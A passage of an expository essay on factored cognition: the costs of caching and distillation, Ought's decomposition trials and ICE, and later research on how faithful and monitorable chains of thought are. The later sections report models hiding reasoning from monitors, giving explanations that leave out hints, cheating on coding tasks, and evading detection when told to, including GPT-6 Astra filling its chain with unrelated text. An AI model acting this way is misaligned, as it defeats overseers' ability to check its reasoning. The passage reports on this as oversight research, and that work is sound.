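*Caching* also reduces the cost. The program stores the answer to each call with its full input, and returns the stored answer when an identical input recurs. For example, if someone asks whether a trial used a placebo and later asks how many participants stuck to the treatment, the program may need the list of trial arms both times, but it has to work out the list only once.

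Reusing a stored answer saves more calls when the question is higher in the tree. In the 106-call tree, it saves one call for a bottom question and 26 calls, nearly a quarter of the total, for one of the four questions just below the top. Those larger questions probably repeat less often, because they stay closer to the user's particular question. Reusing the answer to one of them also would not shorten the delay, because the other three must still be answered before the top question can be.

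Factored cognition suits caching unusually well because nothing outside a worker's task can affect the answer. In one long context, a model's answer to a subquestion may depend on everything that came before, so a program cannot safely reuse it elsewhere. The cache must store each answer with the exact prompt, source text and model version, or the program may return an answer that no longer applies.

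Caching can also spread one wrong answer to every question that relies on it, though a person who finds the mistake can correct it in one place and use the traces to look up which conclusions it affected. If a program sends the model the same question five times to check how consistent its answers are, a cache would repeat the first answer and make the model look certain. Shi and colleagues measured their delays without response caching, so their figures don't reflect any time it might have saved.

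A cache saves time and computation only on questions that the system has already answered. A distilled network saves much more because it can also answer new questions, but a cached answer still has a trace of the reasoning that produced it.

### When distilling pays for itself

Distilling has a cost of its own, because the composed system has to produce the training examples first. Let C_tree be the cost of answering one question with the tree and C_net the cost with the distilled network. Let n be the number of training examples, each of which takes one full run of the tree, and F the cost of the training itself. Answering Q questions costs Q·C_tree with the tree. With distillation it costs n·C_tree + F + Q·C_net. The two are equal when

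Q = (n·C_tree + F)/(C_tree − C_net)

Suppose, with invented figures, that each call costs $0.002, the network needs 50,000 training examples, and fine-tuning costs $2,000. The 106-call tree then costs $0.212 a question and the network costs $0.002. Producing the examples with the tree costs $10,600, so the developer spends $12,600 in advance. The network saves $0.21 on each later question, so the developer breaks even after 60,000 questions.

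Most of that number comes from n. Since C_net is small, the formula is roughly n + F/C_tree, which can never fall below n. A larger tree therefore hardly changes the break-even point. With another level, a question costs $0.852 and the break-even point is about 52,500 questions. With the original tree, it would fall to about 14,600 if the developer needed only 5,000 examples. It would rise to about 146,000 if calls became ten times cheaper and fine-tuning did not, because the network would save so little per question.

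The formula also assumes that the developer runs the tree specially to make training data. Answers that customers have already paid for can be used instead, so an external system costs less to replace the more it sells. A company with a working product may already have 50,000 such answers. Its only new expense is the $2,000 of fine-tuning, which it recovers after about 9,500 more questions.

Distillation takes longer to recover its cost when questions are infrequent. A research group that asks 500 questions a month would need ten years to reach the 60,000 required to break even, while a service that receives 10,000 a day would need six days. Each change to the recipe or the underlying model may require new examples and more training, which restarts the count toward breaking even. A group that improves its recipe every few months, as Ought did by reading traces, could easily never break even.

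Varied questions raise the cost because the training set has to be larger to cover them, and some questions will still fall outside it. Suppose the developer runs the network on every question and also sends the tree the fifth of questions that look unfamiliar. The saving drops to about $0.168 a question, and the break-even point rises to about 75,000 questions. This assumes the developer can tell which questions are unfamiliar, which is often difficult.

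When answers are valuable, computing costs may hardly matter. If the distilled network makes one extra mistake per hundred questions, and each mistake costs more than $21, the expected loss per question is greater than the $0.21 saved, so distilling loses money however many questions arrive. Experiments are needed to determine whether distillation does reduce accuracy. An overseer's ability to examine the reasons for an answer is also valuable, but its value is harder to estimate.

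Delay can favor the opposite choice. If somebody who earns $60 an hour sits idle for the extra 12 seconds, the wait costs 20 cents, almost as much as running the tree. A literature review that runs overnight has no such cost.

### Competing with systems that skip the steps

These costs matter to Christiano because he holds that a safe system has to be *competitive*, meaning that it does a task about as well and as efficiently as any unsafe alternative people could build. Otherwise, competitive pressure gives people an incentive to build and use the unsafe one. Ideally, each potentially unsafe technique would have a safe version that matches it.

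On the illustrative numbers, a tree that makes 106 calls to give the same answer as one call fails this test badly. A general fall in computing prices would leave the ratio at 106, so the tree would still fail. The difference in money would shrink, though, and buyers may stop caring about the ratio once that difference is a fraction of a cent.

People who explain Christiano's scheme often say that nobody can simply run HCH, because the tree grows exponentially. For deep trees, the costs support this claim. With b = 4, ten levels take about 1.7 million calls, or $3,500 per question at the invented price. Fifteen levels take 1.8 billion calls and cost $3.6 million.

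Christiano's scheme avoids exponential growth in cost by distilling after each level. The latest network answers the bottom questions of a one-level tree, so each training example takes six calls, no matter how many levels have already been distilled. At the same invented prices, three rounds cost $7,800 and five cost $13,000. Producing the same number of examples from full five-level trees and training once would cost about $173,000. This comparison assumes that every round preserves the quality of the answers, but a small loss in each round would accumulate.

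This doesn't rule out a shallow tree. A placebo check doesn't need fifteen levels, and an orchestrator can go deeper on one difficult branch without expanding the others. Exponential growth is a decisive argument against external reasoning only for tasks that need deep decomposition on every branch. How many important tasks are like that is an empirical question.

Amplification is meant to save computation as well as add ability, as one reader of Christiano's agenda pointed out, drawing on a conversation with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. A network should learn faster from the amplified system's answers than from the unamplified system's, and if it didn't, developers could just train it to imitate people. In the break-even formula, better answers from the tree could mean a smaller n. A developer who never trains on the tree's answers gives up that benefit, so comparing the running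 costs of the tree and the network understates what competitors gain by distilling.

Christiano allows for a more modest success, where safe systems don't make full use of the available techniques, data and computing but are still good enough to help people in important ways. Such a system could work well for a medical reviewer who pays 21 cents to check a trial and wants to see why the system reached its verdict. A free search engine that answers billions of questions would have a strong reason to distil the system.

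## Ought's trials with people and with language models

Ought began its trials with people because the machine-learning systems of 2018 couldn't do open-ended reasoning. On its project page, *Factored Cognition*, Ought asks which problems would remain unsolvable if someone with 15 minutes could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with its own assistants. In July, Ought (2018) reported that it had run only informal tests with single users. Trials with groups started that autumn.

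### Programming in ten-minute turns

From September to November 2018, volunteer programmers took turns working on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Each worked for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the earlier work. Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* that 103 programmers started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

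One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The 48 hours average out to 72 minutes per problem, so the average relay stopped after about as much work as a single person would have needed, with no extra time for handovers. Many of the 36 unsolved problems therefore look unfinished rather than impossible to solve by relay.

The longest relay, whose failure is harder to excuse, passed through 41 players and took nearly seven hours, but one wrong line of code survived to the end. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in a ten-minute turn. Another relay came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer after 13 turns. One player recalled opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading them. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained task, such as writing a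 fast test for prime numbers.

The relay limited time but not context, since every player could see the whole problem. That makes it a loose test of factored cognition. Ought (2018) pointed out in its December progress report that some players could not have solved the problems alone either. Goldhaber later wrote that he could not tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame.

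### Reading questions in ninety seconds

Ought's web app Mosaic came closer to the idea. It gave each participant one question in a separate workspace, where they could answer it or pass subquestions to others. In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In six, participants worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, and usually had 90 seconds per workspace.

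A question that takes one person 5–10 minutes took a group at least one to two hours when they divided it up, roughly twelve times as long, so the groups finished only a few questions. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and more time, and called factored cognition "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Stuhlmüller said the trials were small and the participants already knew the research background.

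Ought began to limit how many characters a workspace could take in and send out, because the 90-second limit had made people frantic. It also added *oracles*, participants with full background and unlimited time who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition works. Oracles make trees finish sooner, but a finished tree then tests decomposition only on the branches that other participants answered, and someone has to guess correctly which branches are easy.

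### From doing the work to judging it

In March 2019 Ought switched from having participants produce answers piece by piece to having them evaluate experts' answers piece by piece. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that dividing any interesting task had required extremely large trees of subtasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Ought also wanted to use systems trained end to end, as long as people could evaluate the systems' output.

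In the new game, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to make a wrong answer look right. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each one started a new game in which another judge chose between the experts' replies. Nobody could lie about quotations from the review.

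These trees also grew large. One ran for more than two months and involved 195 assignments across 22 people without reaching a verdict. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but many that emerged were specific to the rules of the game or to album reviews. Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

### One step of an argument at a time

The last of these trials is the most informative because Ought fixed the structure of the argument and counted the errors. The trial used film reviews by Roger Ebert (Ought, 2020). An expert who had read a review wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations. Another expert chose quotations to rebut each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed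 only if every step passed.

Ought compared three versions of each case. In the simplest, judges saw the claim with no evidence. In the second, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it, which is a single step. In the fullest, different judges assessed how well the quotations supported each subclaim and how well the subclaims supported the claim.

| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
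|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, in separate steps | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

For each version, Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of the accepted claims true. Judges in the top row had no evidence and were guessing, so their score shows how much that choice alone can raise a result. Only the last two rows are relevant to decomposition, and they differ by one claim in each column. Some judges in the fullest version also saw more text. The trial gives some evidence that quotations help people who have not read a review, and almost none that dividing the argument helps them further.

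The results depend heavily on the pass mark. In the fullest version, the best rule was nearly equivalent to rejecting a claim if any one of its roughly 32 judgements gave a step less than a 23% chance. A more ordinary rule, which required the 25th percentile of the judgements on each step to be at least 50%, had an accuracy of 59%, and only 60% of the claims it accepted were true.

Judges often accepted false claims because they didn't notice that evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic view of history, not its political statement. The rebutter couldn't point out the missing evidence because rebuttals could contain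 only quotations.

Short quotations caused a related problem. A review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim that they were in high school. The reviewer meant immature adults, and one of them was a college graduate. Ought writes S for the claim, q for the quotation and t for the full review:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The context that corrects the impression may be spread over 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal was limited to 200. A step can therefore be wrong even when it is reasonable given everything the worker sees.

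The rule that every step must pass is harder to satisfy in longer arguments. If judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time and one with twenty steps passes 12% of the time. Ought hoped to show that accuracy improves with depth, but its project page lists no dated work between this report and the release of ICE and its tutorial in September 2022.

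### Whether failure with small groups counts

Critics of decomposition accept that some work, such as assembly-line manufacturing, divides well. They doubt that every important problem does, and a few successes with reading questions would not show otherwise. Defenders answer that a small group shouldn't be expected to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook none of them has read. Ought planned from early on to automate repeated steps by caching them, so that trees could grow far beyond what volunteers can do by hand. If the defenders are right, iterated amplification could work even if no trial with people ever succeeds at a hard task.

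The defence is reasonable, but if success would count for the idea and failure would not count against it, the trials could never have given Ought a reason to stop. Failure can fairly be treated as weak evidence against the idea, because these groups were new to the method and lost time learning norms and reading each other's notes. A language model can read a page of notes in seconds, so we can infer little from the twelvefold delay about how long the same tree would take with models.

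The defence also helps Christiano's scheme more than it helps a developer who keeps the steps external and can run only small trees. The misleading quotations are the more worrying result for such a developer, because faster workers would not fix them.

### A loop for repairing programs

Ought had already tried replacing the people with a language model. In 2019 it trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to break up questions such as "Which school that Sir Ernest Rutherford attended has the latest founding date?" The program sent the parts to Google and combined the replies, and it got about 30% of the questions right. Later, EleutherAI's *Factored Cognition* described experiments in which the larger GPT-3 used decomposition on arithmetic tasks it could not otherwise do.

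By January 2023 Ought had a product to improve. Reppert and colleagues describe *iterated decomposition*, a loop that a developer repeats until the program is good enough or the time and money run out:

1. Start with a simple split, such as finding the most relevant paragraph and then answering from it.
2. Run the program on test questions with known answers.
3. Score the results.
4. Open the traces of the wrong answers and find the call that failed.
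5. Repair that call by splitting it further, giving it more context, asking it to reason step by step or rewriting its prompt.

ICE, the trace viewer, supports the fourth step. It records the inputs, outputs and source code of each call, along with any intermediate value that the developer marks. A developer can list all the calls to one function in a table, then sort and filter them, which makes it easier to spot one bad reply among a hundred. ICE also colours the parts of a prompt that the program filled in, so the developer can tell whether a problem lies in the instruction or in the inserted material.

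### Three tasks on held-out papers

Reppert and colleagues started each time from the program that Elicit already used to answer questions about papers. This baseline was already a two-step decomposition, in which a small ranking model picked one paragraph and text-davinci-002 answered from it. All the scores below come from held-out test items.

| Task | Test items | Elicit baseline | New paragraph selection only | Final program |
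|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo | 20 trials | 25% | 10% | 65% |
| Describe participants' adherence | 135 trial arms | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Answer QASPER questions | 100 questions | 38% | 55% | 69% |

On 20 trials, the number of correct placebo descriptions rose from the baseline's 5 to 13 (p = 0.025). In 14 of its 15 failures, the baseline classified the trial as having no placebo, so it did not generate a description.

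Adherence means how many participants stuck to their treatment. The papers reported it for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always replied "not mentioned" would have scored about 59%, more than the baseline did. The baseline wrongly gave that reply for 51 of those 56 arms, and the final program did so for 18. This is a larger improvement than the headline figures show, although the final program also gave answers for 12 arms where the paper had none, up from 6 for the baseline. The reported p-value of 0.006 treats the arms as independent, but many share a paper, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that value suggests.

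QASPER is a set of 5,049 questions about papers on language processing. Reppert and colleagues sampled 100 and applied the methods they had developed for questions about medical trials. They counted an answer as right if it meant the same as an expert's. This test is their best evidence that the improvements carry over to another field, though the final program received worked examples from QASPER.

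### How much of the gain came from decomposition

For adherence and QASPER, the final program has the same two stages as the baseline. The gain came from doing each stage better.

The new selection method gives text-davinci-002 a paragraph and the question, then measures how readily the model would reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". If that sentence has t tokens x₁, …, xₜ, the paragraph's score is

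s = exp[(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)]

This score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens. A low score suggests that the paragraph contains an answer. The program could then pass on several promising paragraphs instead of one. On adherence, the share of relevant paragraphs that it found rose from 9% to 76%. The other improvement was to give the answering call some questions that experts had already answered, as examples of how much detail they wanted.

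Adding stages did not help these two tasks. One extra stage rechecked the selected paragraphs and removed those that seemed unnecessary, and another added missing context to each paragraph. Adding either stage lowered the adherence score from 61% to 54%, and the removal stage lowered the QASPER score from 55% to 53%. The placebo program better supports finer decomposition because its results improved when it asked about each paragraph separately, though the keyword search did almost as well on the yes-or-no question.

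Separating the stages made the developers' work more effective. When Reppert and colleagues gave the adherence program the right paragraphs by hand, its accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. They learned that selecting paragraphs was the main problem and that the answering stage also made errors. Developers can run this test only if selection and answering are separate.

No comparison shows how much the same effort would have improved a single prompt. On the placebo task, the single prompt that Reppert and colleagues tried described 30% of the placebos correctly, compared with 65% for the final program (p = 0.06). But they tried only the obvious wording, and the model could handle just 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer combined, so it often could not have seen the whole paper. The reported gains therefore combine the effects of decomposition, better components and developers' time, and the study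 cannot fully separate them.

The developers also had the correct answers throughout. Two paid workers wrote an answer for each medical test item, and a trusted person at Ought reviewed and often rewrote it. Ought corrected further mistakes it noticed during evaluation. Such corrections can slightly favour the program, because people tend to check an answer key most closely where a program disagrees with it.

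More importantly, the loop relies on outcomes. People chose every repair and could read every step, but they used the final score to decide where to look and whether to keep a change. A forecast of a vaccine's effects over several decades would have no such score, so the developer would have to judge each call by its own logic. Reppert and colleagues distinguish this situation from theirs and did not test it.

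### The forecast of 2023

Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was ahead at the time because models were too weak to do complex tasks in one call. They expected this to change, and thought that without infrastructure for scaling process supervision, outcome-based training would "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise". To prevent that, they wanted programmers to be able to improve a decomposition many times a day, and later wanted models to write the decompositions, find the errors and make the repairs, even while a task was running.

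Longer context windows have since removed part of the advantage that Ought measured. Ought reported that its decompositions mostly helped the model use a long paper more effectively, and many later models can take in a whole paper at once. Outcome-based training has also advanced. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model (2025) to reason at length in text largely by rewarding correct final answers. That fits the forecast, although it is not a direct comparison with a well-developed process-based system. OpenAI's experiment on mathematics problems is evidence against the forecast, since feedback on each step led to better final answers.

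Developers have combined outcome-based training with visible steps, although the forecast presents them as competing approaches. LAMaS, for example, keeps separate calls and learns from results which ones to make. Systems could therefore still use recorded calls even if outcome-based training performs better.

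## Whether separated steps give a truer record of the reasoning

Recorded calls help an overseer only if the record matches what the system did, and a correct answer does not prove that the recorded steps led to it. Researchers have tried to measure this match directly, mostly in chains of thought, though a 2023 experiment also tested separate calls.

### Four properties of a record

*Legibility* means that a person can read and follow the steps. *Coverage* means that the record contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. *Faithfulness* means that the recorded steps produced the answer. *Monitorability* means that an overseer can use the record to detect a particular kind of behaviour, so a record may work for one behaviour and be useless for another. For example, the azithromycin trace would let an overseer catch a misread paragraph, but it might not show that the model had judged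 a paragraph leniently because it recognised a well-known drug.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured the first two properties, legibility and coverage, at Google DeepMind. They had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on each. A chain written entirely in a language other than the user's gets 0 for legibility, but it still gets 4 for coverage if a translator finds every step of the argument in it. To check the grader, they deliberately damaged good chains. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to half the maximum or less, while deleting paragraphs lowered the coverage score and often left legibility unchanged.

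They then graded five *reasoning models*, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. The models scored 97–100% for legibility and 95–99% for coverage. These figures cover only hard problems that the models solved, because an easy problem may need no written reasoning and a model that can't solve a problem may write a poor chain for other reasons. Even so, GPT-OSS 120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to run, sometimes gave a solution that its chain never mentioned.

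Emmons and colleagues deliberately left out faithfulness, because nobody can interpret a network's internal computation well enough to compare it with the text. A complete proof can be legible and have full coverage even if the model reached the answer before writing the proof. Experimenters instead test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the record or the question and seeing what happens to the answer.

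### The 2023 comparison

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues ran such tests on both chains of thought and separate calls. Nearly all of them worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and they used a model with the same base as Claude 1.3, now many generations old. The model answered 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets: yes-or-no questions that require several facts, questions with unstated intermediate steps, elementary science questions, and questions about common misconceptions.

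The model reasoned in three ways. In a chain of thought, it wrote its steps in one context and then answered. In what the paper calls chain-of-thought decomposition, it also used one context but had to write subquestions and answer each in turn. In factored decomposition, it answered the subquestions in separate calls.

One of the questions was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model reads the question and lists subquestions, such as when each band formed. The program sends each subquestion to the model in a fresh context, without the original question or the other subquestions, and gets back 1996 and 2004. If a subquestion contains a placeholder for an earlier answer, the model fills it in once that answer arrives, revises the list and sends out the next batch. When the model signals that it has enough information, it receives the original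 question with all the subquestions and answers in a final call, and picks an option.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the resulting records in three ways:

- *Truncation.* They cut each record off after every step, including before the first, and asked for an answer from what was left. If the model already gives its eventual answer with most of the record missing, the rest had little influence. Let s(f) be the percentage of questions on which the model reaches the same answer after seeing a fraction f of the record. The score is the area above that curve, ∫₀¹ (100 − s(f)) df, which is roughly how often a cut changes the answer, averaged over all the places to cut.
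- *Corruption.* The same model, in a different context, inserted a mistake into one step. The reasoning model then rewrote the rest of the record from that point and answered from the altered version. The score is the percentage of answers that changed.
- *Biased context.* They added something that should not affect the answer and that the model was unlikely to mention. In one version the user suggested a wrong option. In the other, the right option in every worked example was "A". A fall in accuracy means the bias influenced the answer, and the researchers never saw a record mention it.

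| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation sensitivity | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Corruption sensitivity | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy change, average of both biases | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |
| User suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 | −29.1 | −9.2 |
| Examples always answer "A" | −1.2 | −2.8 | +2.1 |

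The model got about 50 fewer questions right with factored decomposition than with chain of thought. With worked examples but no written reasoning, it scored 79.7%. Chain of thought added 6.3 points to that score and factored decomposition added 2.1, so moving the steps into separate contexts removed two-thirds of the benefit of written reasoning. Some of the loss came from subquestions that made no sense without the original question. The model sometimes repeated such a subquestion unchanged and again got no useful reply.

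The middle column shows how much of the improvement came from separation. On the corruption test, 19 of the 24 points gained came from writing subquestions and answers, which a model can also do in one context. On the truncation test, that format alone added less than a point, and separate contexts added nearly nine. On the wrong-suggestion test, the format alone made results worse, and only separate contexts helped. A developer who tells a model to list its subquestions in one long reply may therefore get a record that looks much like a trace without making the model any less susceptible to an outside suggestion.

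Factored decomposition reduces the suggestion's effect because the calls that look up facts don't include it. The calls that choose the subquestions and pick the option do include it, and they probably account for the remaining 9.2 points. The average of −3.6 makes the method look better than it should because it includes a 2.1-point gain on the other bias, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to noise. The three methods hardly differed on that bias.

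A record can also score well on truncation and corruption tests because the final answer relied on an error in it. Suppose a lookup call returns a wrong date and the final call uses it, although the model would have guessed the right option unaided. The answer is wrong, but it depends on the record, so the sensitivity score rises. Part of the lost accuracy and part of the gained faithfulness may therefore come from the same events. An overseer may still prefer this trade-off, because a wrong date in the trace is easier to find and correct than a wrong guess with no recorded reasoning.

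Different tests also catch different failures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) distinguishes three ways a written chain of thought can be unfaithful. The model can justify an answer it had already settled on, use the text to carry out computation that the text doesn't describe, or hide information in its choice of words. Biased contexts test for the first, and changes to the record test for the second. To test for the third, a tester rewords the record without changing its meaning and checks whether the answers get worse. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not run the rewording test.

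### What the tests leave out

All of this concerns the path from the recorded steps to the answer. If the program sends subquestion qᵢ to a call f, which replies aᵢ = f(qᵢ), and a final call g returns the answer

y = g(q, a₁, …, aₙ)

then truncation and corruption measure how strongly y depends on the replies. They don't examine f. The trace records that The Shins formed in 1996, and the tests can establish that the final call used that date, but whether the model remembered the date, inferred it from an album or guessed it remains unknown.

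A program in which one call does all the analysis and another repeats its verdict would get the highest possible score on these tests, even though its record would not explain the verdict. Sensitivity scores are therefore informative only when the record covers the reasoning in steps small enough to check.

The final call g is also opaque. In the 2023 experiment, it read the original question along with the replies, so it could ignore the replies. Sometimes the replies supported more than one option and the model still picked the right one, with nothing in the record to explain the choice. Ought's placebo recipe avoids this problem by using a fixed final rule.

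### Reasoning models and why their chains reveal anything

Claude 1.3 came before reasoning models. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noted that they had tested only one model on four kinds of question, and that further training might change the trade-off. Several later studies test reasoning models on a single chain of thought, so they update the first column of the table but not the last.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave models hints and, where a hint had influenced the answer, checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of these cases, compared with 39% in an earlier study of the same model. *Lie to Me* attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Because such factors can shift the result by 36 points, a single faithfulness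 percentage is hard to interpret on its own. Even at the higher rate, the model failed to acknowledge the hint in about one in four of the cases where it influenced the answer.

*RFEval* (2026), which inserted altered reasoning into models' chains, found that reinforcement learning after the main training can make chains less faithful. Developers who reward only the final answer may get a model with accurate answers but incoherent written reasoning. On tasks with one right answer, models were also more likely to correct an inserted error without saying so. An overseer would then get the right answer, but the record would still contain the error and would not show when the model stopped relying on it.

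*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from competing laboratories and other organisations, gives two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal misbehaviour. The first is *propensity*, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to. The second is *necessity*, which comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers. To feed a late result back into the early layers, the model has to write it down as a token and read it again, so any long enough series of dependent steps must pass through the text.

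The stronger reason to trust written reasoning is that models need it for some tasks, but Korbak and colleagues note limits to this. The need to write guarantees that some of the reasoning is in the text, but people may not be able to understand it, and the incriminating part may be missing. It also applies only to tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing, and there are fewer of these as models do more reasoning internally. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning.

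Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor chains of thought fragile because ordinary engineering decisions could end it. Heavier training on results could let the text drift away from normal English. A penalty for long chains could remove steps that a monitor needs, and new architectures could let models reason at length without text. Direct supervision of the chain might also make it a less accurate account of how the model decides. This complicates Ought's safety case, which relies on people supervising the steps. Korbak and colleagues accept that supervision might make the reasoning safer, but say that researchers don't yet understand the tradeoff.

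### Written reasoning against latent reasoning

In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026) tested whether an overseer could still detect bad behaviour without readable text. They used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards, and compared versions that wrote a chain of thought, versions that replaced it with a few numerical (latent) states, and a version that answered immediately. The latent versions used CODI and SIM-CoT, which both train a model to reason internally from examples of written steps.

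The monitor had to detect when a model relied on a hint. Ferreira and colleagues asked each question twice, once without a hint and once with a sentence in which the user suggested the correct answer. They counted the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to match. They chose correct hints because a monitor could spot reliance on a wrong one from the answer alone. They also fine-tuned the models to use hints, since some had hardly responded to them.

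Monitors received only the run with the hint and had to classify whether the hint had changed the answer. Some monitors were language models trained to read the available text. For the latent versions, this text came from the *logit lens*, a technique that translates an internal state into the words it most resembles. Other monitors were *probes*, small classifiers trained on the model's internal states as it produced its answer. The scores below come from question sets that the monitors were not trained on. A score is the chance that a monitor rates a random case of hint reliance higher than a random case without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

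| How the model reasons | Maths, from text | Maths, from internal states | Common sense, from text | Common sense, from internal states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent (CODI) | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Latent (SIM-CoT) | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| No reasoning | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The kind of task mattered more than whether the reasoning was written. When a model used the hint on a maths problem, its final answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% when it did not use the hint. Such a chain is unfaithful because the answer didn't come from it, but the contradiction can reveal to a monitor that the model relied on the hint. On common-sense questions, the model could usually write a plausible argument for whatever the user had suggested. When Ferreira and colleagues created an artificial mismatch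 by replacing those arguments with ones from other questions, the text monitor's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

The paper concludes that latent reasoning is not necessarily less monitorable. The table supports this for maths, though translated latent states score 0.06 to 0.10 below written chains there. The support is weaker for common sense. On an unfamiliar question set, scores for the latent models' monitors fell by 0.14 to 0.25, except for a simple rule that only compared the answer with the hint, while scores for monitors that used written chains fell by about 0.05. One probe on a latent model fell almost to chance.

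The probes also had an advantage that an overseer often lacks, because Ferreira and colleagues trained them on labelled examples of the one behaviour they were meant to detect. A person who reads text can notice something that nobody had thought to label, such as a plan to contact a supplier. The models in this experiment were also not trained to evade the monitors. Ferreira and colleagues leave open whether probes would still work after such training, and point to earlier work in which attacks on latent-space monitors succeeded.

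Latent reasoning also makes faithfulness harder to test. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that run the same layers several times before producing a token. In such a model, the series of internal states is the causal path to the answer, whatever text accompanies it. The paper concedes that its researchers could not alter those states the way experimenters alter a written chain, so tests that truncate or corrupt a chain would not work on them.

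### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, the kind of decline Korbak and colleagues had warned about. OpenAI had a monitor answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed Astra's answer or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The monitor saw only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. When it saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most chain lengths. It also generally did worse when it saw everything, but it did better when it saw only the actions and outputs.

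Most of the decrease occurs because Astra writes shorter chains, and more often writes none or almost none, so the monitor has less to read. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap narrowed, and for longer chains it largely closed. It remained in two evaluations, where something OpenAI had added changed Astra's answers and the chain gave a reason that looked independent of it.

Astra also relies less on its written chain of thought. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tested it on competition maths problems without allowing written reasoning. Astra could solve about half of the problems that take a person 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve about half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the figure is roughly right, much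 of the reasoning that models once had to write out can now happen without text.

Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules there, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. In one case, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a history question it had to answer. Astra filled the chain with legible text about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, included none of its reasoning about the question, and then answered correctly.

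Astra avoided detection more often than its predecessor when OpenAI instructed it to. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide substantial reasoning inside unrelated text. On maths problems that needed written working, a monitor with full access always noticed the work. OpenAI stresses that Astra respected security restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in its alignment tests, and gives this as its reason for releasing the model. Those results are a reason to expect less misbehaviour, but they don't indicate whether monitors would detect it.

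Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which would let it do more reasoning internally. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. The experts Fortune spoke to were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent that other companies might take further. Davies and Bearman also report that Google DeepMind has called its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones, though it describes the model's chain of thought as still legible and informative.

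Outside overseers may see less than OpenAI does. Customers receive summaries of Astra's reasoning instead of the raw chain of thought, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing in the institute's longest simulated cyberattacks.

### How far this applies to separate calls

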